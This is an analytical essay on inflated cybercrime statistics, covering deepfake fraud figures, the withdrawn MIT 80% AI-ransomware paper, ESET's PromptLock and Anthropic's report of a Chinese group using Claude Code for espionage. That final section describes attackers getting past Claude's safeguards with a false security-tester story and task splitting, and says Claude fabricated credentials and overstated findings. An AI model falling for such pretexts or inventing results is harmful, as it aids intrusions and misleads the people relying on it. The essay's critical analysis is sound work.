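*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) found that society spent far more on defending itself against the new computer crimes than the criminals earned. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. The researchers recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals, advice that an antivirus company has little reason to give. Their 2019 update, quoted in *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Schneier, 2019), reached broadly the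 same conclusions.

Some of the largest costs in the 2012 study are little better than guesses. For its estimate that users spent $10 billion a year cleaning up infected computers, the researchers started from a consumer survey whose reliability they called "highly questionable". The finding also rests on antivirus spending, which they estimated at $3.4 billion a year worldwide, more than three times the cost of the largest new fraud in their table. But the table has no entry for stolen business secrets, which made up most of Detica's total and were the subject of McAfee's survey, so the study does not show that those losses were small.

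### A 3,000% rise in deepfakes

Criminals have used deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice, to steal large sums. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call in which they faked his chief financial officer and several colleagues. It is much harder to tell how common such frauds are.

One popular figure came from Onfido, a company that checks identities online for banks and other businesses. On 15 November 2023 Onfido (2023) announced a 31-fold increase in deepfakes between 2022 and 2023. Entrust, which bought Onfido the following year, gives the same increase as 3,000%. The two figures agree, because the percentage counts only what was added:

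(31 − 1) ÷ 1 = 30 = 3,000%.

A rise from one case to 31 is a 3,000% increase, as is a rise from 10,000 cases to 310,000. Onfido's announcement did not give the number of deepfakes in either year, but it did say that the company processed millions of identity checks a year and that less sophisticated fraud made up 80.3% of all attacks. To fool checks that a live person was present, fraudsters mostly held up a screen playing a video.

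At the same time, Onfido announced a product called "Fraud Lab", which creates artificial attacks to train its detection software. Onfido said the lab had improved detection of fraud in face and other biometric checks ninefold in six months. If that improvement fell within the period of the count, some of the growth could have come from catching deepfakes that the company would earlier have missed, but Onfido gave too little detail to tell. A ninefold improvement could turn a rise of about three and a half times into one of 31 times.

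The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI. Its entry *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), an AI-generated summary of Onfido's findings, states that the attacks "have caused significant financial and identity-related harm". Onfido had reported growth in the deepfakes it found and fraud it had prevented, neither of which measures what victims lost. The monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but a reader could easily mistake the entry for independent confirmation.

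A year later the company led with a different figure, in Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024). That rate comes to about 105,000 attacks a year, which may be many or few depending on the number of checks. Sumsub, a rival seller of identity checks, gave a more useful figure that month. Deepfakes made up 7% of the fraud attempts it had analysed, while forged documents made up 50% (Carrier Management, 2024). Sumsub also found that deepfakes had increased fourfold in a year, which supports Onfido's claim that the problem was growing quickly. Even so, forged documents were still about seven times as common as deepfakes.

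### Deloitte's $40 billion

Warnings about deepfakes also often include a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024) reported the forecast in June of that year.

Deloitte started with the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It scored each type for how much generative AI might help the criminals, then assumed growth rates for slow, medium and fast adoption of AI, based on past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists. The $12.3 billion is therefore best read as a total for fraud of all these kinds, most of which needed no AI. The $40 billion includes the same ordinary fraud. The arithmetic is also imprecise, since growth at Deloitte's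 stated rate of 32% a year would bring the total to only about $37 billion.

Companies that sell protection have dropped this distinction. DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, describes the $12.3 billion as "deepfake-enabled financial crime" in *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*.

In April 2026, the FBI published its first separate count of AI-related crime, covering 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that people who mentioned AI in their complaints lost $893 million, by their own account. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts losses from all internet crime at $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

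Deloitte's forecast has so far been fairly accurate for internet fraud as a whole. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion would give $21.4 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total, though that total also includes some crimes other than fraud. But the FBI's figures do not show that AI caused most of the increase. Losses rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, nearly five times all the losses linked to AI in 2025.

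Deloitte's forecast for AI-enabled email fraud against businesses looks much too high. In its fast-adoption scenario, this fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027. According to the FBI, all business email fraud, with or without AI, cost $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3 billion in 2025. Total losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's figure.

The FBI's count of AI crime also has weaknesses. The bureau says the true number may be higher. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned or a message was written by a machine, and some may wrongly blame AI. But the FBI adds up the losses in complaints without scaling them up, so an exaggerated claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the total.

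Many fraud victims never complain to any agency. The FTC received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses for 2025, a record, and one of its officials said in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that this was a fraction of the real amount. The Consumer Federation of America, which does not sell security products, tried to correct for the missing reports. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives its estimates as $148 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, each about seven times what victims had reported to the FBI. Multiplying both by the same factor leaves AI's share at about 4%, so the estimates do not show whether victims of AI fraud are more or less likely than others to complain.

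### Victims who cannot pay

On 1 October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and linked the operator to the Saudi government. Abdulaziz had been working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi on a campaign against the Saudi crown prince. On 2 October Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Nobody has established what part the spyware played in the decision to kill him.

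Security firms seldom write about attacks on people like Abdulaziz. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, such as activists, charities and journalists, and 22 had civil society as their main subject. Eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

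When the firms did report attacks on civil society and attributed them to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. Independent researchers found attacks by those three states, but also by Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and other governments missing from the commercial reports. Most of the firms were based in North America, where customers worried more about America's rivals than about governments such as Ethiopia's.

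Maschmeyer and colleagues explain the gap by the way firms advertise. Buyers can seldom judge protection by its results, so firms show their skill by analysing an impressive attack. They publish the analysis for free to attract buyers for their private reports and protection services. A researcher at the security firm Kaspersky described the purpose as a "PR-coup". The best subject is a new technique used by a famous attacker against an important victim. Charities and activists have little money to spend on security, and attackers can often break into their accounts with cheap, familiar methods. One campaign against Tibetan activists cost an estimated $1,000.

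The percentages alone do not prove this explanation. Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, or therefore what share of reports should cover them. The researchers acknowledge that the independent reports are not a neutral standard either, because the centres that wrote them concentrate on civil society. Deibert himself directs Citizen Lab. Firms may also miss some of these attacks because they mostly see their customers' networks, which would produce the same gap even if no firm deliberately left victims out.

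Better evidence comes from attackers whose targets are known. APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 of the commercial reports. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, second only to governments at 24%, and the security firm SecureWorks found a share of 36% in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 reports mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since the first commercial report on the group, in 2014, had described its attacks on journalists.

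A second group, Tropic Trooper, attacked Tibetan activists as well as Asian governments and companies. Five commercial reports described the group without mentioning activists. One, by the security firm Trend Micro, listed an internet address beginning with "tibetnews" among its indicators of compromise but did not discuss what the address implied. The researchers call such evidence suggestive but not proof.

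A commercial interest can therefore lead firms to understate a threat as well as to inflate one, which limits how reassuring a seller's silence should be. In the invented example of 1,000 possible threats, silence was reassuring because the seller warned about 95 of the 100 real ones. If the victims cannot pay, the seller might instead warn about only 10 of the 100 real threats and none of the 900 unreal ones. Of the 990 threats it does not mention, 90 would be real, so its silence would lower the chance that a threat is real only from 10% to about 9%.

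Figures on AI fraud can have the same gap. Onfido counts attacks on the identity checks of businesses that hire it, so its data would not include a criminal who phones a pensioner using a grandchild's cloned voice. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Their losses rose 37% in a year, compared with 26% for the whole population.

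## Two claims about AI ransomware in 2025

Two widely repeated claims in 2025 connected AI with ransomware. In April a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT took the paper offline after security researchers criticized its evidence. In August the antivirus company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment, but ESET had said from the start that it had not seen the program in a real attack.

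### How the paper reached 80%

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, put the figure in their subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". They wrote that they had analysed more than 2,800 incidents, so a reader might assume that they had looked for signs of AI in each one. Instead, they labelled eight ransomware groups as users of AI and added up all the attacks by those groups:

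815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

They then divided the sum by a total of 2,811 attacks:

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%.

This method counts every attack by a labelled group, whether or not the attack involved AI. The largest group, LockBit, accounts for 815 attacks. If one of its members had once used a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note, all 815 would count. The paper's most careful sentence fits this calculation, attributing 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". The summary makes a much stronger claim, that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

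The total is also misleading. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware attacks, but a later table lists attacks by ten groups, and their figures for 2024 add up to 2,811. The total therefore leaves out every other ransomware group. The ten are the eight labelled groups plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199, so the famous percentage is the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups. The later table also describes all ten as "AI associated", which would raise the share to 100%. The paper gives the period as 2023 and 2024, but the total covers only 2024, and the table lists another 2,751 attacks for 2023.

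The claim depends on the labels, and the footnotes give them little support. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which made 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the footnotes cite advisories from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that helps organisations defend their networks. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the footnotes cite a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which would not be evidence about 2024 even if the forecast came true. For Cactus and DragonForce, they cite security firms' pages, which describe how one firm detected Cactus and a single attack by DragonForce.

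Only the footnote for FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups, leads to a source that is plainly about a group's use of AI, an analysis by the security firm Check Point. Elsewhere, a table lists 29 threat actors that the authors say use AI. They cite a Microsoft post and a list on GitHub for the whole table, without explaining which source supports which label.

The share changes enormously with the choice of groups:

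| Groups whose attacks count as AI attacks | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten groups in the later table | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight labelled groups | 2,272 | 81% |
| The eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 52% |
| The eight without the four that rest on CISA advisories | 565 | 20% |
| FunkSec alone | 74 | 2.6% |

The 2.6% figure is no better an estimate of AI use, because it also counts every attack by a group. It shows how much of the 80% comes from groups for which the paper gave little or no evidence of AI use.

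The paper did present some behaviors as signs of AI. Clop's ransomware skips unimportant files, REvil set its demands by what a victim could afford, and LockBit often attacks at night or on weekends. But criminals can do all of this without AI. The paper even listed WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. If any effective attack counts as a sign of AI, the argument is circular in the way Kaufmann described in the case for the Iraq war.

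One of the paper's supporting statistics has a similar fault. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had risen by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source was a press release from the security firm SlashNext, which announced a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers all phishing emails, whether or not AI wrote them, and the launch is only the starting date for the count.

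### What the critics could and could not see

The strongest public criticism came from two security researchers in late October 2025. Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense", as reported in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He monitored many of the groups and said the claims about them were untrue. He also noted that Emotet, which the paper associated with AI, had not existed for years. Beaumont called such material "cyberslop", meaning baseless claims about AI threats from which trusted institutions profit.

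Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, said that he laughed at the paper's title and then laughed harder at its method. His more useful objection was that the paper seemed to count any group known to use AI for anything at all, and never explained how even that was established. By that standard, 80% might be too low. Chatbots were so common by 2024 that somebody in almost every criminal group may have used one. The claim would then be true, but a company could learn nothing from it about how attacks had changed.

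Beaumont also wrote that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and many people who investigate break-ins agreed with him. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators usually see the victim's network, and a criminal who uses AI to write a program or plan an attack may leave no trace of it there. AI developers can sometimes see how criminals use their models. In August 2025, about two months before Beaumont's remark, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that criminals had used Claude to break into organisations, steal data and write ransom notes. Their demands sometimes exceeded $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*.

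A 2026 investigation shows how hard it is to identify AI use from the victim's side. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security firm Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack on British schools in which AI appears to have done part of the work. Bitdefender had not investigated such a case before, and its researchers could not establish which model the attacker had used, or even whether a person had copied instructions back and forth by hand. If a long study of one attack leaves these questions open, nobody could have determined the role of AI in 2,811 attacks from published advisories. For the same reason, the critics cannot prove that the true share was close to zero.

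Other reports give a better idea of what companies needed to defend against. Gooding compared the paper with Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which ransomware was involved in 44% of confirmed breaches. Attackers mostly got in with stolen passwords or through software flaws. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found criminals using AI for phishing and impersonation, but described AI-driven malware mainly as laboratory demonstrations. Gooding's employer, Socket, also sells security products and competes for the same budgets, but the comparison is easy to check because both reports are public.

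A company that believed the 80% figure might have bought AI defences before requiring its staff to use multi-factor authentication. Beaumont thought that a lack of multi-factor authentication and password-stealing malware explained the real incidents far better than AI did.

### A vendor's paper under MIT's name

Safe Security sells a platform that uses AI to estimate a company's cyber risk. Siegel and colleagues recommended AI-driven risk estimation and, in a footnote to that recommendation, cited an article on Safe Security's website about how its product was "transforming" risk management.

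The title page identified two of the four authors as Safe Security employees, one of them a co-founder, but the paper did not disclose that its lead author, Michael Siegel, sat on the company's advisory board. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that two MIT academics had such board ties and that Safe Security was funding the collaboration. Siegel also directed the research group that issued the paper, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a consortium that companies pay to join.

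The arithmetic would have been just as poor with a different funder, but the university's name made the figure look independent. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan linked to the paper in its *Newsletter #59*, and MIT Sloan then published an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

News sites soon picked up the claim. On 11 September 2025, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, credited the figure to MIT Sloan alone in the headline, although the article also named Safe Security. The same day, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that "This statistic isn't theoretical" and that AI had "powered" the attacks. Rosenquist (2025), in the syndicated blog post *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, added that criminals were adopting AI faster than anyone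 had predicted. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, went furthest by presenting the attacks of two unlabelled groups, Play and Medusa, as a finding about ransomware without AI.

The following month the security firm CrowdStrike published a survey of 1,100 security leaders, 38% of whom ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their greatest concern. As the threat analyst Harlan Carvey pointed out, such a survey measures what people fear. It cannot show how often the attacks happen. Respondents who had read the September headlines also had reason to be afraid.

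MIT took the paper offline by 31 October 2025, the day after Gooding's article, and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that his group was working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with a paper that gave a measurement to two decimal places. That point also resembles the CSIS commission's admission that it lacked meaningful measures of security.

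MIT Sloan also rewrote its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The article no longer gives the percentage, and according to an editor's note, MIT has removed references to a paper "that is being updated". It still advises using AI for security, including for automated risk analysis, and still invites readers to learn about joining the consortium. The editor's note was unchanged in May 2026, and no revised paper appears to have come out since.

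### PromptLock

ESET announced PromptLock on 26 August 2025 as the "first known AI-powered ransomware". The program used a freely available language model to write some of its own code as it ran. ESET's researchers had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

ESET's researchers did not know who had written PromptLock, and said so. ESET (2025) wrote that it "was not spotted in actual attacks" and was probably a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or an unfinished project. A copy in PrimeTel's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), dated 28 August, contains the same passage, so ESET did not add the caveat later to save face. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) also reported the caveat that week.

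ESET's press release of 27 August was more alarming. Its headline dropped the word "known", and the caveat was immediately followed by the statement that "the threat it represents is very real". Anton Cherepanov, a senior researcher, added that AI had made sophisticated attacks "dramatically easier", and the release ended with the company's usual advertisement for its products. It also mentioned that PromptLock contained a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin. A criminal who wanted to collect a ransom was unlikely to use that address, which supported ESET's view that the program was not ready for real attacks.

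Many headlines left out the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had a subheading about hackers finally finding a use for AI models on their own machines. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* included the phrase "why we should all be worried", though the article itself called PromptLock a proof of concept. The news site BleepingComputer fit the caveat into one word, with a headline that began "Experimental PromptLock ransomware". That headline is listed in CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), the daily bulletin of Austria's computer emergency team.

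Researchers at New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, created PromptLock. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without marking it as academic work, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype left out several things real attackers need, including ways to spread between computers and advanced ways to avoid detection. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program would not work outside a laboratory.

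The researchers estimated that a complete attack would cost about $0.70 in fees for a commercial AI model. This figure covers only what they tested. A criminal would also have to break into the victim's network, avoid detection and collect the money.

On 3 September ESET added an update at the top of its original article, saying that academic researchers had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" PromptLock. ESET said this supported its belief that the program was a proof of concept, but maintained that "our findings remain valid" and that PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

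Whether that defence works depends on the meaning of "ransomware". If it means a kind of software, ESET's claim was reasonable, because the prototype could find, steal and encrypt files under test conditions. The NYU team made a similar claim to be first. But most people understand ransomware as something criminals use, and a "case" of it suggests a victim, which PromptLock did not have.

Some reports of the correction exaggerated ESET's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* stated that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild" (in use by real attackers), although ESET had written the opposite. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* used the same phrase, but also reported that ESET had described the code from the beginning as unfinished or a proof of concept.

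The university also gained from the confusion. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, told CyberScoop that it was "a stroke of luck" that the team had put the file on VirusTotal, and that coverage had spread widely because the program seemed to be in the wild. He told iTnews that the episode showed such systems could deceive security experts. That claim is too strong, because ESET's experts had correctly judged that the program was probably a demonstration, and they could not have learned from the code alone who had made it or why.

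### Comparing the corrections

ESET corrected its claim eight days after announcing it, while the MIT paper stayed online for more than six months. ESET may have been slower than this suggests, since NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says the company learned the truth after two days. ESET had published the fingerprints of seven files, so anyone who had the same files, including the people who made them, could recognise what it had found. The MIT paper included no list of attacks and no definition of AI use, so critics could show that its evidence was missing but could not count the attacks again themselves.

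ESET also left its original text in place and explained what had changed, whereas MIT removed the paper and did not identify any error in its note. A reader who had quoted the 80% figure could not tell from the note whether the number was wrong or the authors only wanted to improve the wording. Critics had to link to a copy of the paper in the Internet Archive.

Neither correction appeared everywhere the original claim had. ESET's press release still had no update in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine added the NYU findings to its article on 5 September 2025 and noted the date of the change. TechRadar reported that several outlets had cited the MIT paper, but did not mention that TechRadar had cited it too.

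ESET then weakened its own correction. In a press release of 16 December 2025, it announced that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" that year with the discovery of PromptLock. A laboratory prototype with no victims is poor evidence for this claim, and the real extortion that Anthropic had reported in August would have been better evidence. The same release did acknowledge that criminals still used AI mainly for phishing and scams. But TechRadar covered the announcement under the headline *AI-created ransomware and NFC attacks lead the surge in new cyberattacks*, and Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat* called malware like PromptLock "an active threat". Three months after ESET's correction, news coverage was again describing the NYU experiment as though criminals were using it.

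In October 2026, a different source reported a figure very close to MIT's. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives a share of attacks, but the article describes a survey in which 84% of victims reported that criminals had used AI against them. The two shares can differ widely. If 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them faced AI in only one of those attacks, AI would have played a part in 84 of 300 attacks, or 28%. Victims, like investigators, also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. Still, criminals had far better AI models in 2026 than in 2024, so a high share was more plausible by then.

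A remark by Bob McArdle of the security vendor TrendAI, who has no commercial reason to play down the threat, makes the 80% claim for 2024 look even less likely. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he described the previous few years of ransomware as "stagnant", which would be a strange description of a period in which AI had taken over four-fifths of attacks. McArdle expected AI to make ransomware more dangerous and profitable within the next year. His forecast has a deadline, but no one could prove it wrong unless he also said how much more dangerous he expected ransomware to become.

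## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, which investigators on the victim's side usually cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on the misuse of their own products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that looks for suspicious activity, works out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who it was, then bans the accounts and improves the company's safeguards. Besides the extortion campaign, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

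Anthropic made a much larger claim on 13 November 2025, when its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company called GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins, or as many as four according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic did not name the victims. It said that the hackers had not broken into the American government, but would not say whether they had tried.

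The hackers had written software that split the work into small tasks and passed them to Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run programs. They claimed to be security professionals testing a client's defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave some of the reasons under oath that December, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide, their choice of targets, and their work schedule, which matched Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.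 The company kept some of its evidence secret. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy replied that cyberattacks are complex to trace and accused the United States of trying to "smear and slander" China.

Some outsiders wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested they wanted to be seen. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available.

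### What the 80 to 90% measures

The claim that spread furthest was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic's accounts differed on what that percentage was a share of. In the full report, it was a share of "tactical operations". In Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, it was a share of "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted this difference. Graham told Congress that it was a share of the work that had previously required humans, but in his written statement it was a share of the campaign's tasks.

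Claude's share of the work depends on whether the total includes building the software that directed it, which people did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called building that software the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic did not publish the hours involved, but suppose the tactical work would have taken people 1,000 hours and Claude did 900 of them, or 90%. If the software took another 500 hours to build, Claude's share of the whole campaign would be 900 ÷ 1,500, or 60%.

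Anthropic also did not publish a calculation. It wrote that the percentage came from an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, people contributed 3% to 5% of the time, well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic attributed to them. Anthropic may have counted tasks instead of time, but then a routine scan would carry the same weight as the choice of a target.

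People chose the targets, approved each move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign had four to six such decision points. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have needed about ten people without AI, but that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

Anthropic also wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check all its results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews that took only a few minutes. Anthropic used milder wording in the summary, writing that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented credentials. Graham repeated the stronger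 wording in his testimony and said that most of the attempted break-ins had failed.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary's figure for the attack's peak speed from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure could have been a thousand times too high. Anthropic dated the correction and quoted the mistake, which MIT had not done when it withdrew its ransomware paper. After the December hearing, Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, still used the wrong figure in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* to argue that people could no longer respond fast enough to such attacks. He also described the targets as American, although Graham had told Congress that they were foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop's article began with a different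 error, stating that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when that was roughly the number they had targeted.

### Nothing for other victims to check

Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like Anthropic's, so that other organisations can search their own records for the same traces. A match can reveal an unnoticed break-in, and matches at several organisations independently support the original report.

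Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that the company had left them out to avoid being challenged. The Stack contrasted Anthropic with the security firm Volexity, which had reported a month earlier that another group with suspected links to China was using language models. Volexity published indicators, although it could not see the group's conversations with a model and had to infer the use of AI from clues such as nonsensical decisions.

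This criticism matters more than the others because it concerns people who may have been harmed. Anthropic notified the victims it knew about, but it could see only what the hackers did through Claude. If the hackers also attacked other organisations from the same servers without using Claude, those organisations had no public information that would help them find out.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop. He gave no detailed reason. One possible reason is that publishing a server's address alerts the hackers that investigators have found it, so they may abandon it while the authorities are still watching. Another is that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act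 of 2015 protects American companies from some liability when they share threat data in specified ways, and a company that publishes the same data may not have that protection. At the hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the law was due to expire the following month.

Such reasons could justify withholding addresses and victims' names, but they do not explain why Anthropic left out much else. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that readers still did not know how often people had to intervene, how reliable Claude's results were, or which tasks ordinary software could have done just as well. Anthropic could have given error and intervention rates without exposing a victim or a source.

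### Old tools and few successes

The hackers relied mostly on free, widely available programs for testing security. Beaumont said that they "aren't inventing something new" and that defenders could already detect these programs. Anthropic had also reported that the hackers used common tools, but drew the more worrying conclusion that other groups could easily copy the method. The use of existing tools does not contradict the claim that Claude did most of the work, but it does suggest that potential victims needed better basic security more than a new kind of defence. In the report's favour, Forrester observed that attackers rarely need new techniques to break in.

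Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. Four of the 30 attempts succeeded, or about 13%. Anthropic gave no success rate for comparable espionage by human teams, so nobody can say whether people would have done better. A low rate might still be worthwhile for the hackers. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten people and broke into four organisations, ten people working without it would have to break into 40 to match that rate per person. This comparison leaves out the work of building the software.

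Dan Tentler, a security consultant, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". His frustration with the models was a reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not show what a well-funded team could do with purpose-built software. Anthropic had also described many of the failures he complained about.

### A report that also advertises the model

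In the report, Anthropic defended continuing to release models that people could misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It added that its investigators had used Claude extensively on the case, and it advised security teams to experiment with AI. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released models that anyone could download.

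Anthropic used the case to influence policy. Graham asked Congress for more government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and continued limits on advanced chip exports to China. He argued that Anthropic had caught the hackers only because they had to use an American model. The chip limits would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

But Anthropic admitted in the report that the hackers had got past Claude's safeguards with a false story, that they had launched their campaign before the company noticed, and that Claude had invented some of its results. A company inventing a case to promote its product would have little reason to include these details. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath, and told Congress that the attacks had gone on for up to two weeks before Anthropic detected them. So there is good reason to believe that the campaign took place and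 that Claude did much of the work, but much less reason to trust the exact percentage.

Forrester thought critics asked too much of AI developers by expecting them to write like the best security firms. It argued that everyone in the field had expected attackers to use AI agents eventually, and that Anthropic's report gave evidence of how close fully autonomous attacks were. Readers who already expect a development, however, are less likely to notice gaps in the evidence for it.

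### What later reports added

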